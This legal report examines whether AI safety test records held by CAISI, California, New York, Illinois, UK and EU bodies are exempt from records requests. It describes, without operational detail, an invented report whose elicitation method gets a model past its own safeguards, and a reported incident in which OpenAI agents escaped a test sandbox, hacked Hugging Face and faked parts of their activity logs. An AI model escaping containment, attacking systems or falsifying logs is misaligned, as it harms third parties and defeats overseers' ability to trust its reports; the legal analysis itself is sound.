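Within the federal government, such evidence would naturally go to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US Commerce Department body that tests AI models under voluntary agreements with their developers. If a developer sent CAISI its own test report, the report would probably become an agency record, which anyone could request. CAISI could refuse to release most of it. Its best ground would be FOIA's Exemption 4, which protects confidential business information. The Supreme Court made that exemption much easier to use in 2019.

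### When company information counts as confidential

Exemption 4 covers trade secrets. It also covers "commercial or financial information" that an agency obtained from a person, including a company, if the information is "privileged or confidential". Congress did not define "confidential", so the courts had to define it.

In *National Parks and Conservation Association v. Morton* (1974), a conservation group wanted the Interior Department's financial records on companies that ran concessions in national parks. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that such information was confidential if its release was likely either to make it harder for the government to get necessary information in future or to substantially harm the competitive position of the company that supplied the records. An agency that wanted to withhold a company's records therefore had to predict the effects of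 releasing them.

The same court relaxed the test for volunteered information in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992). After the Three Mile Island accident, the nuclear industry had set up an institute to study safety problems at power plants. The institute wrote candid reports, based partly on what plant staff told it in confidence, and gave copies to the NRC on condition that the agency did not pass them on. A public interest group asked for the reports. By seven votes to four, the court ruled that information a company volunteers is confidential if the company would not customarily release it to the public, even without proof that release would cause competitive harm.

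An AI developer's report to CAISI looks much like those nuclear safety reports, in that the industry examines itself and voluntarily shares the results with the government. The group that lost in 1992 objected that an agency with the power to demand information could instead ask companies to volunteer it, and so help the industry keep it secret. That objection applies to AI too. The court answered that FOIA does not require agencies to use their powers in the way that makes the most information public. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on that court, was among the four dissenters.

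*Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) went further. A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each grocery store received in food stamp payments. After a trial, a district court found that releasing the data would not cause the stores substantial competitive harm, and ordered the department to release it. The department did not appeal, but a grocers' trade association did. The Supreme Court ruled for the grocers, six to three, and rejected the competitive harm test because the statute contains no such test. The Court held that information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

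Since that decision, it matters much less whether a developer volunteered its results or was required to submit them. If a future law required developers to send test reports to CAISI, Exemption 4 could still cover them, unless that law made the reports public.

### Does the government have to promise secrecy?

The government had promised to keep the grocers' figures private, so the Supreme Court did not decide whether information is confidential without such a promise. Later in 2019, the Justice Department told agencies that they could treat privately held information as confidential even if they had given no assurance either way. Under that guidance, a company usually loses protection only if the agency indicated, when it received the information, that it would disclose it.

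Courts in Washington have mostly moved in the same direction. In a 2021 case about small oil refineries that wanted relief from renewable fuel rules, a district judge treated privately held information as generally confidential unless the agency had said or clearly implied that it would not keep it private. In a 2020 case, the Small Business Administration's application for pandemic loans had warned borrowers that the agency would release their names and the exact loan amounts. *The Washington Post* and other news organisations asked for this information, and a judge ordered the agency to release it.

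A developer is therefore safest if it gets a written promise of confidentiality before it sends anything. But an agency's promise cannot override FOIA, so CAISI would still have to release any requested information that no exemption protects. CAISI could also use the rule to support disclosure, by telling developers in advance which results it will publish.

### Does release have to cause harm?

The newspaper in the grocery case filed its request before Congress added the foreseeable-harm rule in 2016. The rule applies unless another law forbids release. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington confirmed that an agency must meet this rule as well as show that an exemption covers the record. The court sent back a case over an outside monitor's report on the bank HSBC because the lower court had not properly considered the rule.

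Judges disagree about which interest Exemption 4 protects. In 2019 a federal judge in California, ruling on subcontracting plans that military contractors had filed, thought it protected privacy itself. On that view, every release of private information does the relevant harm, so the 2016 foreseeable-harm rule adds nothing. The federal appeals court in New York disagreed in *Seife v. FDA* (2022), a journalist's suit for records on a drug's approval. It held that the agency must foresee harm to the submitter's commercial or financial interests. The journalist still lost because the drug company had explained how competitors could use the material.

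The New York approach brings back part of the old competitive harm test and would help requesters seeking AI safety results. Many requesters may be able to use it, since people can bring a FOIA suit in the district where they live, so a reporter living in Manhattan could sue CAISI there.

The agency could reply that it does not need to foresee harm, because another law already forbids the release. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information without legal authority, and in a 1987 case the appeals court in Washington held that the act covers at least everything that Exemption 4 covers. The Justice Department has taken this position, but it would leave the 2016 rule with almost no effect on business records, which gives a court reason to hesitate.

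### Is a safety test commercial, and whose information is it?

A requester could also argue that a measurement of danger is not "commercial" information. In 1983 the appeals court in Washington rejected a similar argument about safety data on artificial eye lenses, because the manufacturers had a commercial interest in data they needed to get their products approved. The same court was stricter in 2023, in a case where the Justice Department had withheld information that could identify the companies that supplied it with an execution drug. The court held that information must be commercial in itself, and does not become commercial just because its release could make a company lose business.

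AI test results probably meet either standard if the developer uses them to decide whether and how to sell a model. The argument is weaker for research unconnected to any product, such as a study of why models deceive their users.

Exemption 4 also applies only to information the agency obtained from someone else. In 2010 the appeals court in New York ordered the Federal Reserve to release records of its emergency loans to banks, partly because the Federal Reserve had generated the information itself by making the loans. Much of CAISI's work is running its own tests on models that developers let it use. CAISI generates the scores from those tests, so Exemption 4 might protect them only where they reveal something the developer supplied. A developer that sends CAISI a written report may therefore have a better claim to secrecy than one that lets CAISI discover the same facts by testing its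 model.

### Notice to the company and suits to block release

An agency must usually warn a company before releasing its business information. Under an executive order that President Reagan signed in 1987, the agency notifies the company if the company marked the information confidential or if release could reasonably be expected to cause substantial competitive harm. The company then gets a reasonable time to object. If the agency overrules the objection, it must explain why in writing and name a release date, which gives the company time to go to court. The agency does not have to consult the company if it has already decided to withhold the record.

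A lawsuit to stop an agency from releasing records under FOIA is called a reverse-FOIA suit. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the carmaker tried to stop a defence agency from releasing reports on its hiring of women and minorities. The Supreme Court held that FOIA itself gives companies no right to block release, because its exemptions allow agencies to withhold records but don't require them to. But a company can sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for challenging agency decisions, and argue that release would break the Trade Secrets Act. The judge normally reviews the agency's reasons and the material the agency had when it decided, so a developer needs to include its evidence of harm in its first objection.

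These suits can delay release for years even if the company eventually loses, as GE's suit over the Reed Report did. By the time a court allowed CAISI to release an evaluation, the developer might have replaced the model several times.

### The cybersecurity sharing law

Exemption 3 covers records that another statute specifically keeps from the public. That statute must either leave the agency no choice about withholding the records or set particular criteria for withholding them. If Congress passed it after October 2009, it must also cite Exemption 3. For AI developers, the most important example is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), Congress passed the act after discussing with companies what protection they would need to share what they knew about threats.

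The act protects two kinds of information. A "cyber threat indicator" is information needed to describe or identify a threat, such as a weakness in software, a method of defeating a security control, or the harm an attack caused. A "defensive measure" is something that detects, prevents or reduces a threat, for example a filter that recognises specific malware. Under the U.S. Code, a company may share either with others "for a cybersecurity purpose".

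Once a company has shared this information with the federal government under the act, agencies must withhold it "without discretion", in Congress's words. This requirement also overrides state, tribal and local records laws. A requester cannot obtain the information by arguing that release would be harmless, because the 2016 rule does not apply where a statute forbids release. The act's protection is therefore much stronger than Exemption 4's, but it covers a narrower class of information.

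Sharing an indicator does not waive any privilege or trade secret protection that applied to it. A developer whose lawyers had commissioned a test could tell the government about a weakness the test revealed and still claim attorney-client privilege in court, although sharing a privileged report with an outsider would normally put that claim at risk. U.S. Congress' *H. R. 2029*, the spending bill that contained the act, also limits agencies to using the information for cybersecurity and a short list of other purposes, including prosecuting certain crimes.

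The act's protections do not all apply in the same circumstances. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *NonFederal Entity Sharing Guidance* (2024) explains that the act may authorise a company to share information without protecting it from lawsuits over the sharing. To get that liability protection, a company generally has to use channels run by the Department of Homeland Security. A developer that emailed an indicator straight to CAISI could probably rely on the FOIA exemption but not on the liability protection.

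The act is in force as of early December 2026 but is due to expire on December 11. It first expired on September 30, 2025, after which companies could still share information but could no longer rely on the act's protections (Inside Privacy, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Allowed to Sunset*). On November 12, Congress revived it through January 30, 2026 (Inside Privacy, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*), and later extended it to September 30. A stopgap funding bill then moved the date to December 11 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

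The federal law on sharing cyber threat information has lapsed twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The second lapse was apparently a short gap after January 30. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the law's protections through 2035, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). But Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, as Roll Call reported in *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

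If the act expires again, information that companies shared while it was in force stays protected, because the expiry clause makes an exception for it. A developer that shares information during a gap would have only Exemption 4 to rely on, unless Congress later covered the gap retroactively.

### What CAISI promises developers

Little is public about the confidentiality terms in CAISI's agreements. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, earlier made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier developer.

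The legal form of an agreement could matter as much as its wording. Federal laboratories often work with companies under cooperative research and development agreements. The statute that governs these agreements forbids a laboratory to disclose confidential business information it gets from its partner. It also allows the laboratory to withhold results of the joint research for up to five years if they would have been confidential had they come from the company. If CAISI's tests were done under such an agreement, this statute would allow the government to withhold its own scores, which Exemption 4 does not cover. The Congressional Research Service does not specify whether the NIST agreements are of this kind.

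CAISI can also publish what it finds, but it may be doing so less. In June 2026 Senator Ted Budd wrote to ask about reports that officials had directed CAISI to stop publishing the results of its tests on frontier models (Senator Budd's office, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). If those reports are right, people who want the results will depend more on records requests.

### One report, taken apart

In an invented example, a developer tests a new model for its ability to break into computer networks and sends CAISI the report two weeks before release. Its agreement with CAISI has a confidentiality clause. The report has four parts:

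- The scores. The model completed 31 of 40 break-in tasks, while its predecessor completed 12.
- Details of the model's design and training.
- A method for eliciting the ability. With a certain sequence of prompts and some extra software, the model gets past its own safeguards and completes 38 tasks.
- A comment by a manager: "The filter still misses some of these. A competitor launches on the 10th, so I would release now and patch later."

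A month after the launch, a reporter asks CAISI for the whole report.

The design details are the easiest part to withhold. Under FOIA, federal courts in Washington, D.C., define a trade secret narrowly, as a commercially valuable secret that is used in making a product and results from innovation or substantial effort. A training method could fit that definition. Even if it did not, it would be confidential commercial information, and CAISI would win under any of the harm tests because a competitor could use it. An official who released the details could face prosecution under the Trade Secrets Act.

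Whether CAISI must release the scores depends on what the developer publishes. If the developer published the 31 out of 40 score at launch, the score is no longer private and CAISI must release it. If it publishes such scores for most of its models but not for this one, the reporter can argue that developers do not customarily keep them private. If it never publishes such scores, they probably qualify as confidential.

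CAISI might then have to show harm. In the 1983 case on eye lenses, the appeals court wrote that competitive harm meant harm from competitors' use of the information, not embarrassing publicity. A rival learns little from a score of 31 that it could not learn by testing the released model. The reporter would therefore have a reasonable chance of getting the scores in New York, although a judge who thought that Exemption 4 protected privacy itself would let CAISI withhold them.

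The elicitation method is the most dangerous part to release, but FOIA has no general exemption for dangerous information. Agencies used to rely on Exemption 2, which concerns internal personnel rules, to withhold records that might help people break the law. The Supreme Court ended that in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), a case about maps and data on explosives stored at a naval base. The Court suggested that the Navy consider other exemptions or ask Congress for a new one.

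CAISI could use Exemption 4 if the method has commercial value, for example because it makes testing cheaper. It could also use the 2015 act, because the method looks like a way of defeating a security control. The reporter might reply that the act covers controls that protect a computer system, and that a model's refusal to help a hacker protects other people's systems. CAISI would probably win that argument if the method got the model to help with hacking. If the same method got the model to explain how to make a pathogen, the act would be harder to apply, because a pathogen does not threaten an information system. CAISI would then need Exemption 4, or Exemption 1, which covers information properly classified to protect national security.

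Exemption 1 is limited by the executive order on classification, under which the government can classify only information that it owns, produced or controls, and only if an authorised official can describe the damage that release would do to national security. Judges rarely overrule an agency's assessment of that damage. A company's report in a government file may meet the control requirement, but classification would not stop the company from publishing its own copy unless the company had agreed to treat the report as secret.

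The manager's comment is the most valuable part of the report to the public, because it shows that the developer knew about a flaw and released the model anyway. Exemption 5 protects memos within and between agencies, including frank advice that officials give before a decision, but it would not cover this comment, because the manager works for a company. In *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users Protective Association* (2001), the Supreme Court refused to apply the exemption to letters from Native American tribes that were seeking water for themselves. An outsider pursuing its own interests is not advising the agency as its staff would.

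That leaves Exemption 4. A launch date is commercial information, and companies keep such discussions private. But the launch has already happened, so competitors gain little from the comment. The developer is more worried that a customer whose network was broken into will use the comment in a lawsuit. A judge applying the New York test could rule either way on whether the exemption covers that kind of commercial harm. The court in *Seife* referred broadly to commercial and financial interests, which may include the cost of a lawsuit, whereas the 1983 court considered only competitors.

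If CAISI's staff wrote their own memo about the report, Exemption 5 would protect the opinions and recommendations they gave before a decision. It would usually not protect the facts, so the reporter might learn from the memo that the model completed 31 tasks, unless CAISI could withhold the score under another exemption. Since a 2021 ruling by the appeals court in Washington, agencies have also had to explain specifically how releasing such a memo would harm their deliberations.

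The reporter would most likely receive a copy that shows the title, date, model name and some headings, with almost everything else blacked out. To get more, the reporter would probably have to sue, and the developer could ask to join that case or file its own lawsuit.

### The White House framework

A lawsuit over a different set of AI records began in September 2026. It arose from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order told officials to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

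Officials also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model counts as covered and give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it. The developer and the government then choose those partners together. The order calls for "appropriate" confidentiality, intellectual property and nondisclosure requirements during the government's access. It does not authorise compulsory licensing.

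The framework could put far more safety information into federal files. The Congressional Research Service says participating companies may face more probing questions about their model design, the data they used and their red teams' findings. It also warns that holding sensitive model details and threat data together would make federal systems a target for attackers.

The White House finished the framework around August 1 but did not publish it. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), an unnamed official acknowledged that the framework was not classified, but told reporters that this did not mean the administration was "going to broadcast them to everyone". Gold's *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026) reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to release the framework.

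Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, used FOIA instead. On August 7 it wrote to the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. In *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), the group asked for the framework's text, its legal authority, and the companies that were or might be taking part. It also asked for the terms, participants and legal authority of GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse where AI companies and others coordinate fixes for software weaknesses.

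The nonprofit wanted a fast answer. It said in its complaint that in June the Bureau of Industry and Security gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with a directive that led to the worldwide suspension of two of its models, and that only unnamed trusted partners regained access to one of them at first. It argued that Congress would soon have to decide whether to renew the 2015 act, which GOLD EAGLE relies on, and that the public could not examine the review that each new model went through.

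On August 17, ONCD replied that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources", according to a declaration that Protect Democracy (2026) filed in court. Earlier that year, ONCD had proposed its first FOIA rules in *Implementing the Freedom of Information Act and Privacy Act* (2026) and affirmed its commitment to "the fullest possible disclosure of records to the public".

The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued all four agencies on September 1. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) asked the court to order the agencies to finish their searches by September 15 and, by September 30, to release the records or justify withholding them.

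The Office of Science and Technology Policy soon released 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that officials had blacked out nearly everything of interest. He could tell that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions, but he could learn almost nothing about what they discussed.

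### The letter of October 30

In mid-September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, records that gave AI companies the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, documents identifying trusted partners, and records on legal authority. On October 30, ONCD answered for all four agencies that they had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them, even in part. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides.

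With the letter came a Vaughn index, the list of withheld documents described earlier. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the entries:

| Withheld records | Pages | Exemptions |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", July 31, 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, May 24, 2026 | 7 | 5 |
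| 28 emails and letters telling AI labs which trusted partners the government had cleared, June 25 to September 17, 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The government's case for withholding is strongest for the draft order. Officials wrote it nine days before the president signed the final version, and it includes a discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. Exemption 5 is meant to protect documents like this. But the government also presented the draft as its only record of the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. If the search was thorough, the agencies had no separate, final document setting out that authority.

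The framework itself is harder to withhold. Exemption 5 does not usually cover a final policy that an agency is applying, as the Supreme Court explained in *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), and Protect Democracy alleges that the administration had already shown this one to selected AI companies. For Exemption 1, ONCD wrote that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", although in August an official had reportedly called the framework unclassified. That official may have been wrong, or have meant only part of the framework. The government can also classify a document after someone requests it, but a senior official must take part in the decision and consider each document separately.

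The claim under Exemption 3 is the most surprising. It relies on the 2015 act, which protects threat indicators and defensive measures that companies share with the government. Officials wrote the framework, and rules for reviewing models are not obviously threat indicators or defensive measures. If the framework contains a few details that a company supplied, the agencies could black them out and release the rest.

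The emails about trusted partners are a closer case. ONCD says it withheld them because the names come from confidential customer lists that companies submitted for national security purposes. A customer list is a standard example of confidential commercial information, so Exemption 4 may well cover it. Protect Democracy could reply that the government's decision to clear a partner is the government's own information, and that the emails must contain some text besides the names. It is harder to see how a customer list could be a cyber threat indicator.

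If a court accepted that last claim, that the 2015 act covers customer lists because companies shared them for a security purpose, agencies could use the act to withhold almost anything an AI developer sent them about its models' hacking abilities, including the scores and the manager's comment in the example above. They would not have to show any harm. As of its November 6 summary, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the government's grounds.

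Protect Democracy is suing to learn what the rules are and who takes part, not to obtain developers' test results. In its complaint, it states that its request does not cover classified information, the classified tests or the thresholds for covered models. If it wins, no evaluation will become public. But the framework may set out the confidentiality terms that the executive order called for. Developers and requesters could then see what the government has promised to keep secret, which would be important evidence in any later dispute under Exemption 4.

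## Which AI safety records do state, British and European laws keep from requesters?

California, New York and Illinois have passed AI safety laws that exempt specific filings from records requests. Federal agencies that want to withhold AI safety reports have to use exemptions Congress wrote for other kinds of records. Britain and the European Union have no list of exempt AI filings either, so officials there apply general rules on confidential information.

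### What developers must publish in California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, in September 2025. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law mainly covers catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. It counts only incidents in which a model gives expert help with a weapon such as a pathogen, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

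A large developer must publish a framework describing how it tests for dangerous abilities, uses outside evaluators, secures unreleased models and responds to incidents. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. It may redact trade secrets and material whose publication would endanger security or public safety, giving a justification where possible.

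The developer must keep the unredacted text for five years but does not have to file it with the state. California's Public Records Act covers only records that an agency prepares, owns, uses or retains, so a requester cannot use the Act to see what the developer blacked out.

### What the state receives in confidence

SB 53 exempts three kinds of record from the Public Records Act:

- Reports of critical safety incidents. A developer must send these to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering the incident. Members of the public can send them too.
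- Summaries of the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. A large developer sends these to the same office every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.
- Reports from covered employees, whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The law protects them if they report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company.

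California's constitution requires lawmakers who limit public access to explain why. The Legislature said that releasing these records could endanger people or hamper the response to an incident. That is a good reason to black out parts of a report, but the exemption covers the whole report, including harmless parts, and has no end date. By contrast, before withholding a record, federal officials usually have to foresee harm from its release and consider releasing part of it.

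SB 53 permits but does not require the office or the attorney general to send incident and employee reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. CalMatters (2025) overstated this when it wrote that incident reports would go to legislators and the governor, possibly with redactions. The law has no similar provision for the summaries about internal models, which the office may show only to staff with a specific need to know.

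From January 2027, the office must report every year to the Legislature and the governor on the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for employee reports. Both reports will combine the information and leave out names. SB 53 does not exempt them, so people should be able to request them. But only a few companies are large frontier developers, and only severe incidents count, so the first report on incidents may cover very few. Neither report has to cover the summaries about internal models, so the public may never learn anything from those, even in aggregate.

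### What lawmakers removed, and what the governor vetoed

An earlier draft of SB 53 would have made developers publish risk assessments for models they use internally. Lawmakers replaced this duty with the confidential summaries, one of several changes that narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Other changes removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

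Outsiders know least about a model while only its developer is using it. While Anthropic was using Mythos Preview internally, for example, published assessments might have been the public's only warning of the model's hacking abilities, but they could also have told competitors and attackers that the model existed.

SB 1047, the broader bill that Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have created more safety records but not opened all of them to requesters. The California Legislature's summary says developers would have had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and show the attorney general the unredacted report on request. The bill would also have exempted developers' safety and security protocols from the Public Records Act. Its main advantage over SB 53 was therefore that officials would have seen more.

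### An attack that California did not count

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The public learned about it from the two companies and from the investigators OpenAI gave access to.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says California's AI law covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. It excludes this deception only in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", so it is less clear than KQED suggests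 whether OpenAI's test was excluded. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, and Mission Local reports that the agents faked parts of their own activity logs.

One can therefore reasonably argue that OpenAI should have reported the attack. The state could reply that the deception did not materially increase catastrophic risk, which is a matter of judgement. If OpenAI filed nothing, there is no incident report for the exemption to protect. But the office may have emails or memos explaining why it thought the attack did not have to be reported, and SB 53 does not specifically exempt those.

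At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. A reporter could not find out by requesting the reports, but could request any log of which companies had filed and when, because a log is not itself a report. The office might still claim another exemption.

California may soon receive more records. In November 2026, the state published recommendations to expand incident reporting and require independent testing throughout a model's training and use, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). If legislators adopt the recommendations, they will have to decide whether to exempt the new filings from disclosure too.

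### New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, as Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) note in *Trust but Verify*, a guide to implementing the California law. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed the first version in December 2025 and an amended one in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

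The main differences in how the three states handle records are as follows:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Filings exempt by name | Incident reports, internal-use summaries, employee reports | Incident reports, internal-use assessments | Incident reports, internal-use assessments, employee reports, unredacted audit reports, auditors' papers |
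| Who may receive incident reports | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies | Other government bodies | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies |
| First yearly report due | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |

In New York, developers will file with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) exempts their incident reports and internal-use assessments from the state's Freedom of Information Law. Unlike California, New York lets the office share the internal-use summaries with other government bodies.

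The amended act in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* leaves some filings open to requests. Every large developer must file a disclosure statement naming its main owners and contacts, and the act does not exempt these statements. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed. It may also require new kinds of reports, for example on what happened after an incident. The exemption does not name these reports, so a developer might have to rely on New York's ordinary trade secret protection.

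Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires outside audits, starting in 2028. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may make the auditor read them on its premises and forbid notes or copies. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted audit report, and sends the redacted report to the state. If officials ask for the report, the developer may still show them a redacted version. The exemption for unredacted audit reports and auditors' papers is therefore a backup, since the state may never obtain them.

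Two of the exemptions seem to cite the wrong section by mistake. New York exempts internal-use assessments filed under section 1421 of its act, but the duty to file them is in section 1422. Illinois exempts employee reports made under section 30, but its rules on employee reports are in section 20. A court would probably correct both, because they would protect almost nothing if read literally. But a requester could argue that an exemption should not extend beyond its text.

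### Secret because the law requires them

These exemptions work in nearly the opposite way to an environmental audit privilege. The Texas privilege does not cover anything a regulator requires a company to report, so the public could read about Samsung's unpermitted shredding unit. The three AI laws exempt certain filings from disclosure even though developers must submit them.

The Texas privilege mainly restricts litigants, while SB 53 restricts people who make records requests. Nothing in SB 53 prevents someone who sues a developer from demanding the company's own copy of an incident report in discovery, and the developer would need another privilege to refuse.

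The usual argument for audit privilege, that companies will not test without it, is less relevant here because California does not have to promise secrecy to get an incident report. It can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if a company fails to file one. The better argument is that secrecy leads to fuller reports. SB 53 requires only a "short and plain statement" of an incident, so a developer worried about publicity could comply while telling officials very little. Lawmakers could also address this by requiring more detail.

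### Records the state exemptions may miss

Suppose a California developer attaches a 200-page test log to its quarterly summary. SB 53 exempts "a report of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use" from public disclosure, but it requires the developer to send only a summary. A judge might treat the log as part of the report or as separate material that the company volunteered. California's constitution requires courts to read limits on public access narrowly, which favours the requester. SB 53 calls for a liberal interpretation to achieve its purposes, but an ordinary statute cannot override the constitution.

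SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents involving models below the computing threshold, but it defines a critical safety incident almost entirely in terms of models above the threshold. A company's voluntary report of a problem with a smaller model might therefore have no protection from disclosure under SB 53.

Emails are easier to obtain. If an official writes to a developer, "Your summary does not explain why you kept using the model after the May test", that email is not a report of an assessment. The office could black out anything quoted from the summary. It could also withhold the email under a general clause of the Public Records Act, which applies if the public interest in secrecy clearly outweighs the public interest in release. But it would then have to justify its decision, which it does not have to do for the summary.

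Another gap is that a state's exemption may not protect copies held by other government bodies. If California sends an incident report to a federal agency, a reporter can request that copy under FOIA, and the agency needs a federal exemption to withhold it. The California Legislature handles requests under its own law, the Legislative Open Records Act, which SB 53 does not mention, though that law has exemptions too. New York explicitly exempts reports that its office passes to another government body, but only from New York's own records law, which cannot bind a federal agency or another state.

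A developer's report might fall outside California's exemption if the developer follows a federal rule instead. The Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as California's, even if that rule does not require the company to send California a copy. A federal agency could then hold the only government copy, and SB 53's exemptions do not apply to federal agencies. New York has the same option but requires the developer to send its office a copy at the same time.

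### Requests to Britain's AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute tests advanced models, often with the developers' cooperation. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so the Freedom of Information Act 2000 covers its records. Anyone in the world can request them, and the department normally has 20 working days to answer. It can refuse if finding the information would cost more than £600, which equals 24 hours of work under the rules. A requester who is refused can complain to the Information Commissioner and then appeal to a tribunal.

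The institute has to use the same exemptions as the rest of the department. Parliament could have excluded it from the act, as it did in 2022 with another research body, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency.

For a report that a developer wrote, the most useful exemption is section 41. It covers information that the department obtained from someone else, if releasing it would be a breach of confidence for which that person could successfully sue. The exemption is absolute, so the department does not apply a separate public interest test. But the public interest still matters, because a court can reject a claim for breach of confidence if disclosure was in the public interest. If the department held the invented report described earlier, a requester would have a stronger public interest argument for releasing the manager's comment about the faulty filter than for releasing the details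 of how the developer trained the model.

The testing agreement may be easier to get. In 2006 a tribunal decided that the terms Derry City Council had negotiated with the airline Ryanair were not information the council had obtained from Ryanair. The same reasoning could apply to the terms on which a developer lets the institute test its models.

The institute's own scores get more protection than CAISI's might. Under section 43, the department can withhold information whose release would be likely to harm anyone's commercial interests, whoever produced it, but only if it shows that the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in release. The department can also use section 22A to delay access to results from continuing research that the institute plans to publish, subject to the same test.

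British law also protects dangerous test methods more clearly. Section 38 covers information whose disclosure would be likely to endanger someone's health or safety, such as prompts that get a model to explain how to make a pathogen. If GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, helped with a test, section 23 would protect anything it supplied, without any weighing of the public interest.

In 2025 the department gave *New Scientist* the ChatGPT conversations of Peter Kyle, then technology secretary. That release is weak evidence of how the department would treat an evaluation, because a minister's conversations with a chatbot belong to the government in a way that a company's test results do not.

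### Europe's two rules

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess serious risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Companies that sign the code of practice also send the office detailed safety reports on their models.

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission to respect the confidentiality of information it obtains. It specifically protects trade secrets, source code, investigations and public security. But it does not exempt that information from Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's equivalent of a freedom of information act. Under that regulation, EU citizens and anyone who lives or has a registered office in the EU can request documents that the Commission has written or received. The Commission has 15 working days to answer. If it refuses, the requester can ask it to reconsider and then go to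 the EU's General Court or complain to the European Ombudsman.

The Commission must refuse a request if release would undermine public security. It must also refuse if release would undermine commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest requires disclosure. In principle, the Commission could therefore have to release a developer's trade secrets.

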